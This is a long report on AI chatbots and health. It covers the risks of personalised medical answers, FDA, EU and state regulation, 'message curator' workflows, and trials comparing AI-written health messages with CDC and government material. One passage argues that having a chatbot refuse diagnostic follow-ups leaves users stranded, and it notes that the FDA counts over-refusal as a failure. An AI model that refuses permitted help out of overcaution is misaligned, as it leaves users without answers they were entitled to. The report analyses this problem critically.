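A woman asks a chatbot why people get headaches behind the eyes, and it lists tension, migraine, blocked sinuses and eye strain. The answer would be the same for anybody, and a health agency could print it in a leaflet. Khan, who teaches medicine at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, recommends this kind of use: "For now, AI should be used to understand medical and treatment facts broadly."

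She then writes that hers began yesterday and gets worse when she bends down, and that her nose is blocked. She asks which of those causes fits best, and the chatbot replies that this pattern is typical of sinus congestion. She will read this as a diagnosis because she asked for one, even though the chatbot hasn't told her that she has sinusitis and a lawyer could defend the sentence as general information.

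Her third question is whether she can take a decongestant and wait a few days. If the chatbot says yes, it has recommended both a treatment and a delay in seeking care, based on a diagnosis it never fully made. She is also 34 weeks pregnant, which she didn't mention because she thought she was asking about her sinuses. A new headache late in pregnancy can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure, so she needs her blood pressure checked today.

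The FDA's paper places software on a scale from giving information to directing action. Hall Render reports that, in the agency's view, an answer can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even without words such as "recommend" or "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. According to Innolitics, the FDA would also judge a conversation by where it is likely to go, because a chat that begins with information can drift into advice.

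A company could try to keep its chatbot from diagnosing by having it refuse the second question. That would leave the woman with a list of causes and no help in choosing between them, which is roughly the position of the people who did badly in the Oxford trial. It would be better for the chatbot to ask whether the headache came on suddenly, whether her vision has changed and whether she is pregnant. But that is taking a history, which is how a doctor begins a diagnosis, so the chatbot would have to go further into diagnosis to protect her than it did when it put her at risk.

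A rule that permits information and forbids diagnosis can't work in a conversation if it is defined by topics or phrases. A rule based on consequences has a better chance. The FDA's examples suggest this approach, placing hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy at the low end of its risk scale and advice about going to hospital for chest pain, or about adjusting insulin, at the high end. A cautious company might let its chatbot discuss likely causes and urge people to get care, but make it much harder for the chatbot to tell anyone they can safely wait. This would lead to more needless visits, and if every question about a headache ends in advice to see a doctor, people will stop taking the advice seriously.

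### What the companies forbid and what they sell

OpenAI's position is awkward because it says Health in ChatGPT is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, yet invites users to connect their medical records to it. Records are useful for explaining a test result or preparing for an appointment. But a doctor would also want them before making a diagnosis, and a user who has just supplied them can reasonably expect a personal answer.

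In October 2025 the company also changed its rules for users, barring them from using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license", including medical advice, unless a suitably qualified professional took part. Some readers thought this meant ChatGPT would stop discussing health. OpenAI replied that its terms had not changed and that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice, according to CTV News' *OpenAI updates policies so ChatGPT won't provide medical or legal advice*. Read literally, though, the rule covered the woman with the headache.

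OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, don't seem to stop people from asking a model about their own health. They prohibit "building or offering AI tools" that give other people advice requiring a licence unless a professional is involved. They also forbid anyone to state or imply that the AI holds professional credentials. A start-up that used OpenAI's models to sell headache diagnoses with no doctor involved would break the first rule, but a person asking about her own headache would not. OpenAI itself offers hundreds of millions of people a tool that answers personal health questions with no professional in the conversation. Whether those answers amount to advice that requires a licence is close to the question in Rosenthal's lawsuit.

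Models have largely stopped including disclaimers in their answers to medical questions. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou gave medical questions and images to models released between 2022 and 2025. About a quarter of the language models' answers carried a disclaimer in 2022, and only about one in a hundred did in 2025. The researchers worry that without disclaimers users will overestimate the authority of the answers.

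Florian Reis and colleagues, by contrast, found a disclaimer or a referral in nearly every answer, but the two studies counted different things. Sharma and colleagues counted only acknowledgments that the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice, not suggestions to see a doctor. Together, the results suggest that chatbots still send people to doctors but rarely mention that they aren't doctors themselves.

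It isn't clear how much patients have lost with the disappearance of disclaimers. A disclaimer under every answer doesn't help people tell which answers to doubt, and they learn to skip it. A specific warning, such as "get your blood pressure checked today because you are pregnant", is far more useful. Still, the old disclaimers did correct one false impression, and companies removed or lost them without showing that users no longer needed them. The placement of warnings also matters. Gregory, in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, reports a Guardian investigation into the summaries above Google's search results. Google had said that these summaries tell people when it is important to seek expert advice, but the newspaper found that the company played down the warnings.

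### The law in late 2026

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. Congress exempted some software that supports health professionals' decisions. In its January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA says its existing policies still apply to device software meant for patients or caregivers. CITI Program, a provider of research training, describes decision support for patients as "generally device territory".

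An app marketed for diagnosing headaches would therefore probably need the FDA's permission. ChatGPT can discuss headaches without it because OpenAI says the chatbot isn't intended for diagnosis, and the FDA hasn't challenged that disclaimer. MedTech Dive reported in September that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the agency's purview. The Petrie-Flom post criticizes this arrangement and calls the name ChatGPT Health misleading, since OpenAI denies that the product diagnoses anything. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health.

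The FDA's August discussion paper doesn't settle the matter. It is not guidance and changes no policy, according to the agency's introductory page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It also leaves open whether a given function is a device at all, which is the most important question for chatbots, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out. The law firm thinks formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later. Patients, providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments on the new paper before the October deadline, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

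The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also defines a medical device by its intended purpose, as stated in the manufacturer's labels, instructions and advertising. A general chatbot whose maker avoids medical claims can stay outside it for much the same reason as in the United States. The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models (models that handle images and sound as well as text) recommends that governments have a regulator assess and approve models intended for health care, and that independent auditors check widely used ones after release. The guidance is not binding, and a general chatbot could also avoid the recommended approval if its maker doesn't present it as intended for health care.

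US states have moved faster, mostly on mental health. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. *State laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) counts six states with laws aimed at such chatbots, omitting Colorado and Maine but including Utah. Moen, whose company makes an app, counted laws that regulate these chatbots as well as bans, and included only statutes he could read in an official text. He also found twelve laws that require companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to refer users in crisis to help.

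California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI products from using titles or phrases that falsely imply that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. *States are writing their own playbook* (Horowitz, 2026) reports that states have also set differing rules on disclosure and on software that takes notes for doctors. These laws would stop a chatbot from posing as the pregnant woman's doctor, but they would still let it tell her that she probably has blocked sinuses if it was open about being a chatbot.

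### Licences for some products, advice for everyone else

One way to allow medical advice within limits is to license the software much as states license doctors. Wachter and two colleagues proposed this in the medical journal JAMA in 2026, and the FDA's discussion paper cites their proposal. The agency's version would start with benchmark tests of the finished product, not just of the model inside it. Clinicians would then confirm the results on real or realistic cases, and monitoring would continue after launch. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, calls this a "competency-based approach".

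The proposed tests address many of the faults that researchers have found in chatbots. They cover follow-up questions, doses adjusted for weight and kidney function, false reassurance, and whether answers change when a question is reworded or a conversation runs long. Refusing too often would also count as a failure. A product could still change after passing, because general-purpose models change every few months, sometimes without the device maker's knowledge. The FDA is asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers would welcome this, but some errors would be discovered only after the product had reached patients.

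Hardly any such products exist. The US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. Innolitics, a consultancy, disputes what this implies and points to UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model to talk to patients, but its decisions follow a fixed protocol. Either way, licensing won't help someone who has a headache this winter, because she will ask whichever chatbot is already on her phone.

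That leaves advice to users. Patient advocates, clinicians, technologists and ethicists are drafting The Health Chatbot Users' Guide, which they planned to publish in 2026 after surveying experts. Digital Health Insights' *Guidance for patient use of AI is in the works* (2026) reported in March that the group had identified three "red lines":

- entering information that identifies you
- using a chatbot in a medical emergency
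- calculating a dose of medicine

The test by Kousar and colleagues provides good evidence for the line on doses. The line on emergencies is sound, but it does little for people who don't realize they are having one, like the woman with the headache, and they need it most. Someone who does realize it will probably call an ambulance anyway. A more useful version would list the symptoms that need emergency care.

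The advice against sharing personal information conflicts with OpenAI's and Anthropic's invitations to connect medical records. It may also make answers worse, because age, medicines and medical history are the details a chatbot most often lacks. People can tell a chatbot that they are pregnant without giving their names, but they can't leave their names out when they connect their medical records.

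By 2016, up to 1.5 million people in England had opted out of Care.data, an NHS plan to join up patients' records. Many of the same patients now paste their test results into commercial chatbots, which Clive Flashman of the charity Patient Safety Learning finds strange. In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, Flashman (2026) calls for someone to teach the public to use these tools safely, though he concedes that the NHS has no obvious mandate to do it.

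## What does a message curator do, and what did the first experiments show?

A health department can have someone check its advice about headaches before posting it, but when a woman asks a chatbot about her headache, nobody else reads the answer before she does. In *Artificial intelligence for health message generation*, Lim and Schmälzle (2023) wrote that it would be irresponsible to use language models to diagnose people or prescribe treatment, because the models lack medical knowledge. But they thought models could improve public health information if health communication experts supervised them as "message curators".

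### Why public messages are easier to check

The facts in a public message are usually settled before anyone writes it. For example, the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommend that women of childbearing age get 400 micrograms of folic acid a day. This B vitamin lowers the risk of neural tube defects, which are serious defects of a baby's brain and spine. A curator can check a draft about folic acid against that recommendation. A doctor checking a chatbot's reply to a patient has no similar recommendation to use, because the right answer depends on the patient.

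Careful checking is also affordable because many people read the same text. If 50,000 people see a post, an hour of an expert's time costs almost nothing per reader, whereas spending an hour on every private chatbot reply would cost about as much as seeing a doctor. But any error the curator misses reaches all 50,000 readers.

A public message doesn't diagnose individual readers, so it avoids the mistake that put the pregnant woman with the headache at risk. It can still be wrong for some readers. Doctors usually tell women who have already had an affected pregnancy to take a much higher dose of folic acid, so a post that gives the standard dose should tell those women to ask their doctor.

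Curators also usually have time to check messages before they are used. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) suggests that health systems generate a library of messages for different demographic groups in advance, validate them, and reuse them.

Emergencies are harder, because people need advice within hours and the facts are still changing. In *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health Message Generation*, Schmälzle and Wilcox (2022) point out that unsettled science also leads to myths, which a model can pick up from its training text.

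### From a goal to a published post

The early experiments and more recent training courses show most of what a message curator does. Suppose a state health department wants more women to take folic acid.

The curator starts with the goal and the audience. Neural tube defects form early in pregnancy, sometimes before a woman knows she is pregnant. A post addressed to pregnant women would reach many of them too late, so the audience has to include women who might become pregnant.

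Next she writes down the facts the post may use, with a source for each. For folic acid, these are the dose, when to take it and what it helps prevent. She can check the drafts against this list, which also leaves the model less to make up.

Then she writes the prompt. In September 2025 the Public Health Communications Collaborative, which supports US health communicators, ran a training session on writing prompts. Its *AI in Action* teaches a formula called RISE, for role, input, steps and expectation. The sample prompt tells ChatGPT to act as a communications specialist and write a message about childhood immunisation that opens strongly, supports its main points with data and tells parents what to do. It also asks for citations, which is the weakest part of the prompt because models sometimes invent references. It would be safer to paste the approved facts and their sources into the "input".

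Drafts take little time to generate, so the curator asks for many. Lim and Schmälzle generated 600 messages about folic acid in little more than an hour. Researchers later used the same procedure for vaping prevention in *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (2023), generating 500 drafts to get the 15 they needed. Karinshak and colleagues recommend keeping a record of every prompt, setting and output. An agency that does this can trace where a bad sentence came from.

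Lim and Schmälzle didn't use most of the drafts. They discarded any that contained clearly false information, cited sources they couldn't verify, gave recipes, or mentioned foreign organisations such as Britain's NHS, which would have confused American readers. The rule about sources is especially useful. One draft sounded authoritative because it attributed the recommended dose to a meta-analysis of randomised trials, but it didn't say which one, so nobody could check the claim.

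The curator corrects drafts that are nearly right, then shows the best ones to people from the intended audience. This needn't be expensive, because average ratings of a message stabilize after about 25 to 30 people have rated it, according to research that Schmälzle and Wilcox cite. Testing shows whether readers understand and like a message, but few of them would notice a wrong dose.

Finally, the department publishes the post under its own name. PHCC's checklist for responsible use requires a named person to sign off and every claim to be traceable to a trusted source. It also requires agencies to disclose AI assistance "when material", but leaves them to decide when that is.

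The department then has to monitor the results. San Francisco's health department reports that its *Living Proof* campaign, in which people who had recovered from addiction told their stories, produced over 210 million impressions and nearly doubled visits to the city's behavioural health website. Neither figure measures how many people started treatment, but a website visit is better evidence of interest than an impression, which may mean only that the post appeared on someone's screen. The curator also has to withdraw or correct old posts when the guidance changes, which is easy to forget with a library of approved messages.

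### What GPT-3 wrote about COVID-19 vaccines

Karinshak and colleagues did their experiments before ChatGPT existed. In the first, they asked GPT-3 for messages persuading people to get a COVID-19 vaccine, and judged whether each draft was accurate, relevant and an attempt to persuade. They counted a draft as usable if it met all three standards without edits. They tested GPT-3 with a bare instruction and with an instruction plus two sample messages. They also gave a bare instruction to a version of GPT-3 designed to follow instructions better.

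| | Bare instruction | Instruction with two samples | Instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 30 | 52 | 10 |
| Usable without edits | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| Accurate | 73.3% | 57.7% | 40.0% |
| Relevant | 40.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |

Of the 92 drafts, 22 (24 per cent) were usable. The table understates how much the samples helped, because a length limit cut off 13 of the 52 drafts written with samples. Of the 39 complete ones, 41 per cent were usable.

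The bare instruction produced the most accurate drafts, probably largely because a draft that made no factual claims counted as accurate. It often produced short, casual lines, including one about somebody who had got a flu shot and hadn't missed work, which contained nothing false but was useless for the purpose. The other prompts produced longer messages with more facts, and so more chances to get one wrong. GPT-3 did reasonably well on general themes such as protecting the community, and worse on specifics.

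One draft announced a nonexistent "CAIV-19 vaccine", a nasal spray that the FDA had supposedly approved to prevent COVID-19. GPT-3 wrote that the vaccine contained live viruses too weak to cause illness, and it reached the length limit as it began to list who shouldn't receive the vaccine. It had probably adapted descriptions of the nasal flu vaccine, which does contain weakened viruses. Every sentence was grammatical and sounded official. A curator who knew which vaccines the FDA had approved would have rejected the draft at once, but one checking only for tone and clarity might not have.

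Another draft had a less obvious error. It correctly called the vaccine a protection against the coronavirus, but then said that people should generally get it "if you are near someone who is infected". A reader could have taken this as a reason to wait, when health agencies were recommending the vaccine to nearly all adults.

Karinshak and colleagues also estimated that an editor would have to change only about four words on average to make an inaccurate draft accurate, and more than five to fix one that was irrelevant or unpersuasive. A false message could therefore look almost the same as a true one, so the curator had to read closely to tell them apart.

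These results come from a 2020 model writing about a disease that wasn't in its training text. A model from late 2026 would be very unlikely to invent a vaccine, and far more of its drafts would be usable. Its mistakes are more likely to be omissions or outdated advice, which are harder to notice than an invented nasal spray.

### Ten chosen drafts against ten CDC posts

For the second experiment, the researchers picked ten of GPT-3's usable drafts, meant to represent its best work, and ten CDC posts about the vaccines. They recruited 852 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read one message, without being told who had written it, and rated its effectiveness and the strength of its arguments on scales from 1 to 5. Participants also rated their own attitude to vaccination on a nine-point scale centred on zero.

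The researchers expected the CDC to win. Instead, GPT-3's messages scored higher on all three measures, and the differences were statistically significant.

| | CDC, vaccinated readers | GPT-3, vaccinated readers | CDC, unvaccinated readers | GPT-3, unvaccinated readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 3.73 | 3.77 | 2.73 | 2.98 |
| Argument strength | 4.07 | 4.17 | 2.76 | 3.05 |
| Attitude to vaccination | 3.46 | 3.61 | −0.39 | 0.50 |

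The differences were tiny among vaccinated people, who made up about two-thirds of the sample. They were larger among unvaccinated people, whom a campaign most needs to reach, though this contrast between the groups was statistically clear only for attitude. Whether readers had been vaccinated mattered far more than who had written the message. Unvaccinated people rated GPT-3's arguments 3.05, a full point lower than vaccinated people rated the CDC's.

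The main problem with the comparison is that the researchers selected GPT-3's best drafts but did not select the CDC's best posts. They assumed that official posts were of consistent professional quality and didn't need curating. But several of the posts weren't really meant to persuade anyone. One reassured people that a fever after the injection was normal, another gave the number of Americans who had received a dose by 26 July 2021, and a third gave advice on listening to friends who had doubts. A post about fever predictably scored lower for argument strength than a direct appeal to get vaccinated. A fairer test would have taken the ten most persuasive posts from the CDC's archive, or asked its writers for ten new ones.

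GPT-3's most successful prompt contained two samples in the style of government health messages, and at least one of the ten chosen drafts came from that prompt. So the experiment partly compared the CDC's messages with selected imitations of similar material.

The chosen drafts were not flawless either. One said without qualification that the vaccine protects people from catching or spreading the virus. Vaccinated people could still do both, and another of the ten drafts correctly warned that no vaccine guarantees complete protection. The overstatement got past people who were checking for accuracy.

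Even a fair comparison would have measured only opinions. Participants earned 75 cents each for a survey of about three minutes, and nobody checked whether the unvaccinated ones later got the vaccine. With only ten messages on each side, one or two unusually good or bad ones could also have shifted the averages. The experiment does show that a person choosing from a weak model's drafts could find ten that the public rated at least as highly as ordinary official posts. That was impressive for the time, but it is far from showing that AI writes better health messages than the CDC.

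### What happened when readers saw an AI label

The third experiment used the same 20 messages with small changes, such as removing links to the CDC. This time 1,496 people each read one message with a source label that named the CDC, a doctor or AI, or with no label. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so some people read GPT-3's words under the CDC's name and others read the CDC's words under the label "AI". The mean ratings for argument strength were:

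| Label | Written by GPT-3 | Written by the CDC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 3.60 |
| CDC | 3.81 | 3.82 |
| Doctor | 3.79 | 3.70 |
| AI | 3.60 | 3.63 |

Without a label, GPT-3's messages again scored higher than the CDC's. With an AI label, their score fell to 3.60, the same as the CDC's messages without a label. Ratings of effectiveness also fell with the AI label, but attitudes to vaccination hardly changed.

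Karinshak and colleagues stress that people liked messages written by AI but disliked messages labelled as AI. The row for the CDC label is more useful to a health department, which would publish messages drafted with GPT-3 under its own name. Under the CDC label, the two sets of messages scored almost the same, so the advantage from the second experiment disappeared in the condition closest to real use.

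The researchers think a lack of trust in AI explains the effect of the AI label. On a five-point scale, participants rated their trust in doctors at 3.98, in the CDC at 3.77 and in AI at 3.10. After a statistical adjustment for trust, the AI-labelled messages scored highest. But the adjusted scores describe readers who trust AI as much as they trust doctors, and few participants did.

The experiment may also overstate how much a label matters in practice. The researchers excluded 120 people who couldn't correctly say which source they had seen, so the results describe readers who noticed the label. Many people scrolling through social media wouldn't notice it. Attitudes to AI may also have changed since the experiment, as the researchers expected they might.

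None of this is a good reason for an agency to keep quiet about using AI. A department can honestly put its name on a text if a curator has checked every claim and the department stands behind it. Disclosing how staff wrote the draft doesn't reduce that responsibility. But the department's name misleads readers if nobody has checked the text, even with a disclosure in the small print.

### Two experiments with folic acid

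Schmälzle and Wilcox had already tried the method with GPT-2, GPT-3's much weaker predecessor. They trained the model further on 11,311 tweets about folic acid, and it then produced 1,000 new ones within minutes. Some were absurd. One recommended drinking four breads, and another told readers to "Take 4 lbs of FA per day!", about four and a half million times the recommended amount.

Schmälzle and Wilcox say that false tweets are easy to spot in practice. That is true of the tweet about four pounds, but other tweets misstated how much folic acid particular foods contain. Few communication experts would know those figures, so a curator would have to look them up. The model also sometimes copied its training tweets word for word, which raises questions about copyright and originality.

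The researchers drew 60 of the 1,000 tweets at random. An editor chose 30 of these after rejecting duplicates, bad advice and anything that contradicted the CDC, and a second person confirmed the choice. The researchers then mixed them with 30 randomly chosen tweets by people and asked 129 students to rate each one from 1 to 5. The AI tweets scored higher than the human ones for clarity (3.58 against 3.34) and quality (3.57 against 3.30). Schmälzle and Wilcox warn that this doesn't show that AI writes better messages, because an editor had screened only the AI tweets. Their warning also applies to the comparison with the CDC.

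Lim and Schmälzle tried to set a higher standard. They used Bloom, a free model that needed no extra training, and had it continue the opening words of popular tweets. They drew 60 of the 600 results at random, kept 30, and compared them with the 30 most retweeted messages about folic acid, half of which came from official bodies such as the CDC. The raters were 109 students and 40 women aged 25 to 35 who lived with a partner and were closer to the audience for such a campaign. Both groups rated the AI messages higher for clarity and quality. The students' average ratings for clarity were 3.77 for the AI messages and 3.22 for the tweets, and for quality they were 3.65 and 3.12, according to a preprint of the study (Lim and Schmälzle, 2022).

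However, people don't retweet a message only because it explains something well. According to the preprint, the most popular tweet was a reaction to the news that the British government would add folic acid to flour. It may have been an excellent tweet, but the raters had to judge whether it would increase public knowledge about folic acid, which wasn't its purpose.

The paper opens with one message by Bloom and one by a person, and asks readers to guess which is which. Bloom's message says that every woman needs folic acid every day, "but even more women need it in their first trimester". This makes no sense, since there can't be more women than every woman. The message also gives no dose, doesn't mention birth defects, and emphasizes the first trimester, although the important thing is to start before pregnancy. The human message tells women to take 400 micrograms a day before and during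 early pregnancy to reduce the risk of neural tube defects. It is less lively, but a curator working from a list of approved facts should prefer it. Ratings of clarity and quality are useful for checking style, but they can't replace that list.

Bloom's messages also resembled one another more than the human-written ones did. This matters for a campaign that needs months of posts, because a curator who judged each draft separately could approve many near-duplicates.

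### Letting a program choose instead of write

Drafts can come from a language model, but also from the many messages people already post about health, some of which are better than anything an agency would write. Chan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Living health-promotion campaigns for communities in the United States*, built a program that picks out posts about preventing and testing for HIV. Because it doesn't write anything, it can't make up false information, such as a vaccine that doesn't exist, but it can select a post that contains some.

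The researchers wanted "actionable" posts, which tell readers what to do, give them the means to do it or describe what others do. Trained coders had sorted 13,314 tweets and found only 607 that qualified, too few to justify a daily search by hand. The researchers used these examples to train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. The classifier ranked new posts, keyword filters removed those unsuitable for men who have sex with men or for a US audience, and one researcher checked the top 200 against CDC advice. A post recommending condoms together with PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection, would pass, but a post describing abstinence as free and the most effective method would not.

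In an online experiment, 260 men who have sex with men each rated 36 posts. A third had been selected by the program and vetted by a person, a third selected but not vetted, and a third chosen at random from posts about HIV. The men rated the program's choices above the random ones, and the vetted posts above the unvetted ones for usefulness, relevance and effectiveness. Part of the difference between vetted and unvetted posts may be due to the program's ranking rather than the human check, because the vetted posts seem to have come from the top of that ranking, while the researchers drew the unvetted ones at random from the program's selections. The vetting also mainly removed profanity, explicit content and details of particular events, so the experiment did not test whether a person could catch medical errors.

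The researchers then recruited 19 health departments and community organisations serving 42 counties. Over eight weeks, each received about 30 suggested posts a day, half of them chosen by the program and vetted, and half picked at random from the remaining posts. Staff didn't know which were which. They published 273 of the program's posts and 39 of the random ones. Chan and colleagues calculate that the odds of publication were about seven times higher for the program's choices.

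That is a large effect, but it measures the program and the curator together, because a person had vetted the program's suggestions and nobody had vetted the random ones. The program's posts got more total engagement from the public because there were more of them, but the average per post didn't differ significantly between the two sets. Dolores Albarracín, who led the project, acknowledges in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* that the studies tested whether agencies changed their behaviour, not whether the recipients did. She planned a randomised trial with residents of Philadelphia. A related project there, *An AI-Assisted Tailoring of Actionable HIV/HCV and Substance Use Treatment Messages*, pairs the selected posts with local services for people who use drugs.

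The agencies published only 312 of about 27,000 suggestions, roughly two a week each, although the researchers had asked for five to ten. Even so, the share of agencies that reported posting about HIV more than once a week rose from 42 to 68 per cent. Albarracín says any agency adopting the system would have to train someone to vet the content. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Used for Real-Time Selection of Actionable Messages* likewise reports the researchers' warning that a brief human check must remain part of the method to keep out harmful content and misinformation.

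### What health departments do now

Health departments have much better tools than the first researchers had, and they can get them cheaply. In August 2025 the US government announced a deal that gave federal agencies ChatGPT for $1 each for a year, as Nicolaus (2025) reports in *Public health communicators finding promise in AI tools*. By late that year Tatiana Lin and colleagues at Wichita State University had run 30 training sessions introducing public health workers to AI. Practitioners were using it to draft plain-language messages and to make images that stock photo libraries lack, such as pictures of rural clinics. These accounts come mostly from people who teach or promote the tools, and they don't show how many departments use models for drafting or how carefully staff check the results.

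Speakers at the training did stress checking. Kristen Hackbarth of the Nevada Cancer Coalition told communicators at PHCC's session to have a policy that defines what they will and won't use AI for and guarantees human oversight. She followed the advice about disclosure by noting on her first slide that she had prepared the presentation with AI assistance. Another speaker, Amelia Burke-Garcia of the research organisation NORC, recommended testing messages with their audience before launch.

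Agencies might be tempted to use some new tools instead of that test. RTI International, a non-profit research institute, is trying out models that create "personas", fictional audience members based on real data. These could help a curator think of objections to a draft, but there is little reason to expect them to replace real readers, because models playing patients in the Oxford trial were a poor guide to how real people behaved.

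Agencies also use AI where nobody can approve the text beforehand. Nurses and inspectors in Johnson County, Kansas, carry about a dozen handheld translators called Pocketalk. The health department had hoped to use them to read foreign vaccination records, but they didn't work well on handwriting and were better for conversation. They sometimes fail on "varicella" but can translate "chickenpox". A nurse who notices a puzzled look can try a simpler word, but she can't review a translation into a language she doesn't speak.

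In Syracuse, New York, a chatbot called Layla answers young women's questions about contraception and sexual health. Local women helped design it and reviewed its responses, and it has since logged tens of thousands of messages. NORC has built chatbots that health departments can train on topics such as vaccines and then pilot in their communities. Such projects depend on source curation, in which people vet the documents, answers or templates a system may use but don't review each reply. This can make a chatbot much safer, but unlike a public post, each reply reaches only one person, and a curator can't check it before she reads it.

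## Do AI-written health messages work better than what agencies already have?

In the first experiments with curated messages, readers rated text from GPT-3 and Bloom at least as highly as human-written text on the same subject. But people can rate a message highly and still not act on it. Later studies have measured whether readers intend to act, and one large trial counted vaccinations and appointments. Some have also compared AI-written messages with good official material, which is the comparison a health department needs because it usually has a leaflet or web page already.

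### What readers prefer

In *Working with Large Language Models to Enhance Messaging Effectiveness for Vaccine Confidence*, Gullison and Fu (2025) found ChatGPT's own vaccine messages formulaic, so they had it rewrite six existing ones to be more interesting in about the same number of words. The originals were mostly tweets, from sources including the CDC, the World Health Organization and a local health department. Then 138 people compared each original with its rewrite, chose the more convincing one, and rated how much more convincing it was from 1 to 5.

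Readers preferred four of ChatGPT's six rewrites to the originals. The average score, with positive numbers favouring the rewrite, was only 0.11, which could easily be chance. The order within each pair seems to have mattered more. Rewrites that came first averaged 0.79, while those that came second averaged −1.21. Four of the six came first, so the preference for four rewrites may have had little to do with ChatGPT's writing.

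Models did better against professional fact-checkers. *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM and Human Experts* (Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations by GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B of health claims from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Ninety-nine US adults, who didn't know AI was involved, each compared five of these explanations with fact-checkers' articles on the same claims. They found the model's text clearer, more complete and more persuasive in about 62 per cent of comparisons, and preferred the fact-checker's article for completeness or persuasiveness in about 30 per cent.

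Readers said they liked the focused presentation and neutral tone of the models' articles. But on automated measures, those articles used less evidence and were harder to read. A curator who followed readers' preferences would often have picked the text with less evidence.

The theme of a message may matter too. Xia, Song and Zhu (2025), in *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages*, studied messages about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer. Sixty students in China rated the persuasiveness of messages on 17 themes, written by GPT-4 and by people. GPT-4's messages were significantly more persuasive on four themes, including side effects and stigma. The human message was more persuasive on convenience, such as distance and time, and the other 12 themes showed no clear difference. The convenience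 result was weak enough that it could be chance, given 17 tests, but it is plausible because a general-purpose model lacks local information such as clinic opening hours.

*Rapid Development and Testing of Behavioral Text Message Reminders for Antidepressant Adherence* (Tropea, Marcus and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to what a curator would do. A team at the University of Pennsylvania wrote 37 reminders, gave them to GPT-4 as examples, had it write 46 more, and reviewed all 83 for accuracy and clarity. When 181 adults taking antidepressants rated the texts for helpfulness, GPT-4's scored 3.12 out of 5 and the team's own scored 2.88. The team wrote both the two best-rated texts and the five worst-rated, so GPT-4 may have been better at avoiding poor messages than at writing outstanding ones. The researchers have started a trial to test whether the reminders get people to take their tablets.

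### A chatbot against a government web page

Another team at Pennsylvania set AI a harder test. Its trial, published in June 2026 as *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, took place in spring 2025 with 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. All had a child who was old enough for the HPV vaccine but hadn't had it, or whose vaccination status was unknown. The researchers randomly assigned the parents to one of four groups:

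- no message
- their own government's material about the vaccine, for at least three minutes
- a three-minute conversation with GPT-4o, writing in its default style
- the same, but with GPT-4o told to keep its replies short and conversational

In the trial by Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), the chatbots had an advantage over the government pages. According to the preprint, *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions*, the researchers told GPT-4o each parent's main reason for hesitating so that it could address that reason directly. The government pages were 589 to 680 words long and were the same for every parent in a country.

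Parents then rated how likely they were to vaccinate the child within 12 months, from 0 to 100. The researchers expressed the results as Cohen's d, which puts the difference between two groups in proportion to how widely people's answers vary:

Cohen's d = difference between the two groups' averages ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures that variation. In the preprint, which analysed 930 of the parents, the default chatbot raised intention by 10.3 points more than no message did. The standard deviation was 23.44 after adjustment for the parents' earlier answers, so d was 10.3 ÷ 23.44, or 0.44. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The published figures, each compared with no message, differ slightly:

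| | Cohen's d straight afterwards | 95% confidence interval | Higher intention at 45 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government material | 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.70 | Yes, modestly |
| Chatbot, default style | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | No |
| Chatbot, short replies | 0.33 | 0.17 to 0.49 | No |

The default chatbot did about as well as the government page at first, but only the page still had an effect after 45 days (7.4 points in the preprint). No group reported vaccinating more of their children than the parents who received no message.

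Scheffler's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* quotes Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the trial's senior author: "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test." If the trial had left out the government material, it would have looked like a success for AI.

Factual errors don't seem to explain the result. A clinician checked 50 of the chatbots' more factual replies and judged them all accurate and appropriate. Parents found the default chatbot more empathetic than the government page, though they rated both chatbots as less effective. The trial doesn't show why the page's effect lasted longer, but it may be because a page covers all the main points in order, while a conversation covers whatever the parent raises.

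The study's conditions favoured the page. Parents couldn't move on for three minutes, and 98 per cent of those given the page said they had read it carefully, which few people do with a government website at home. Parents also chose to spend about 70 seconds longer with the default chatbot than with the page. If a chatbot can keep the attention of people who would otherwise close the page, it could do more good in practice than it did in this study.

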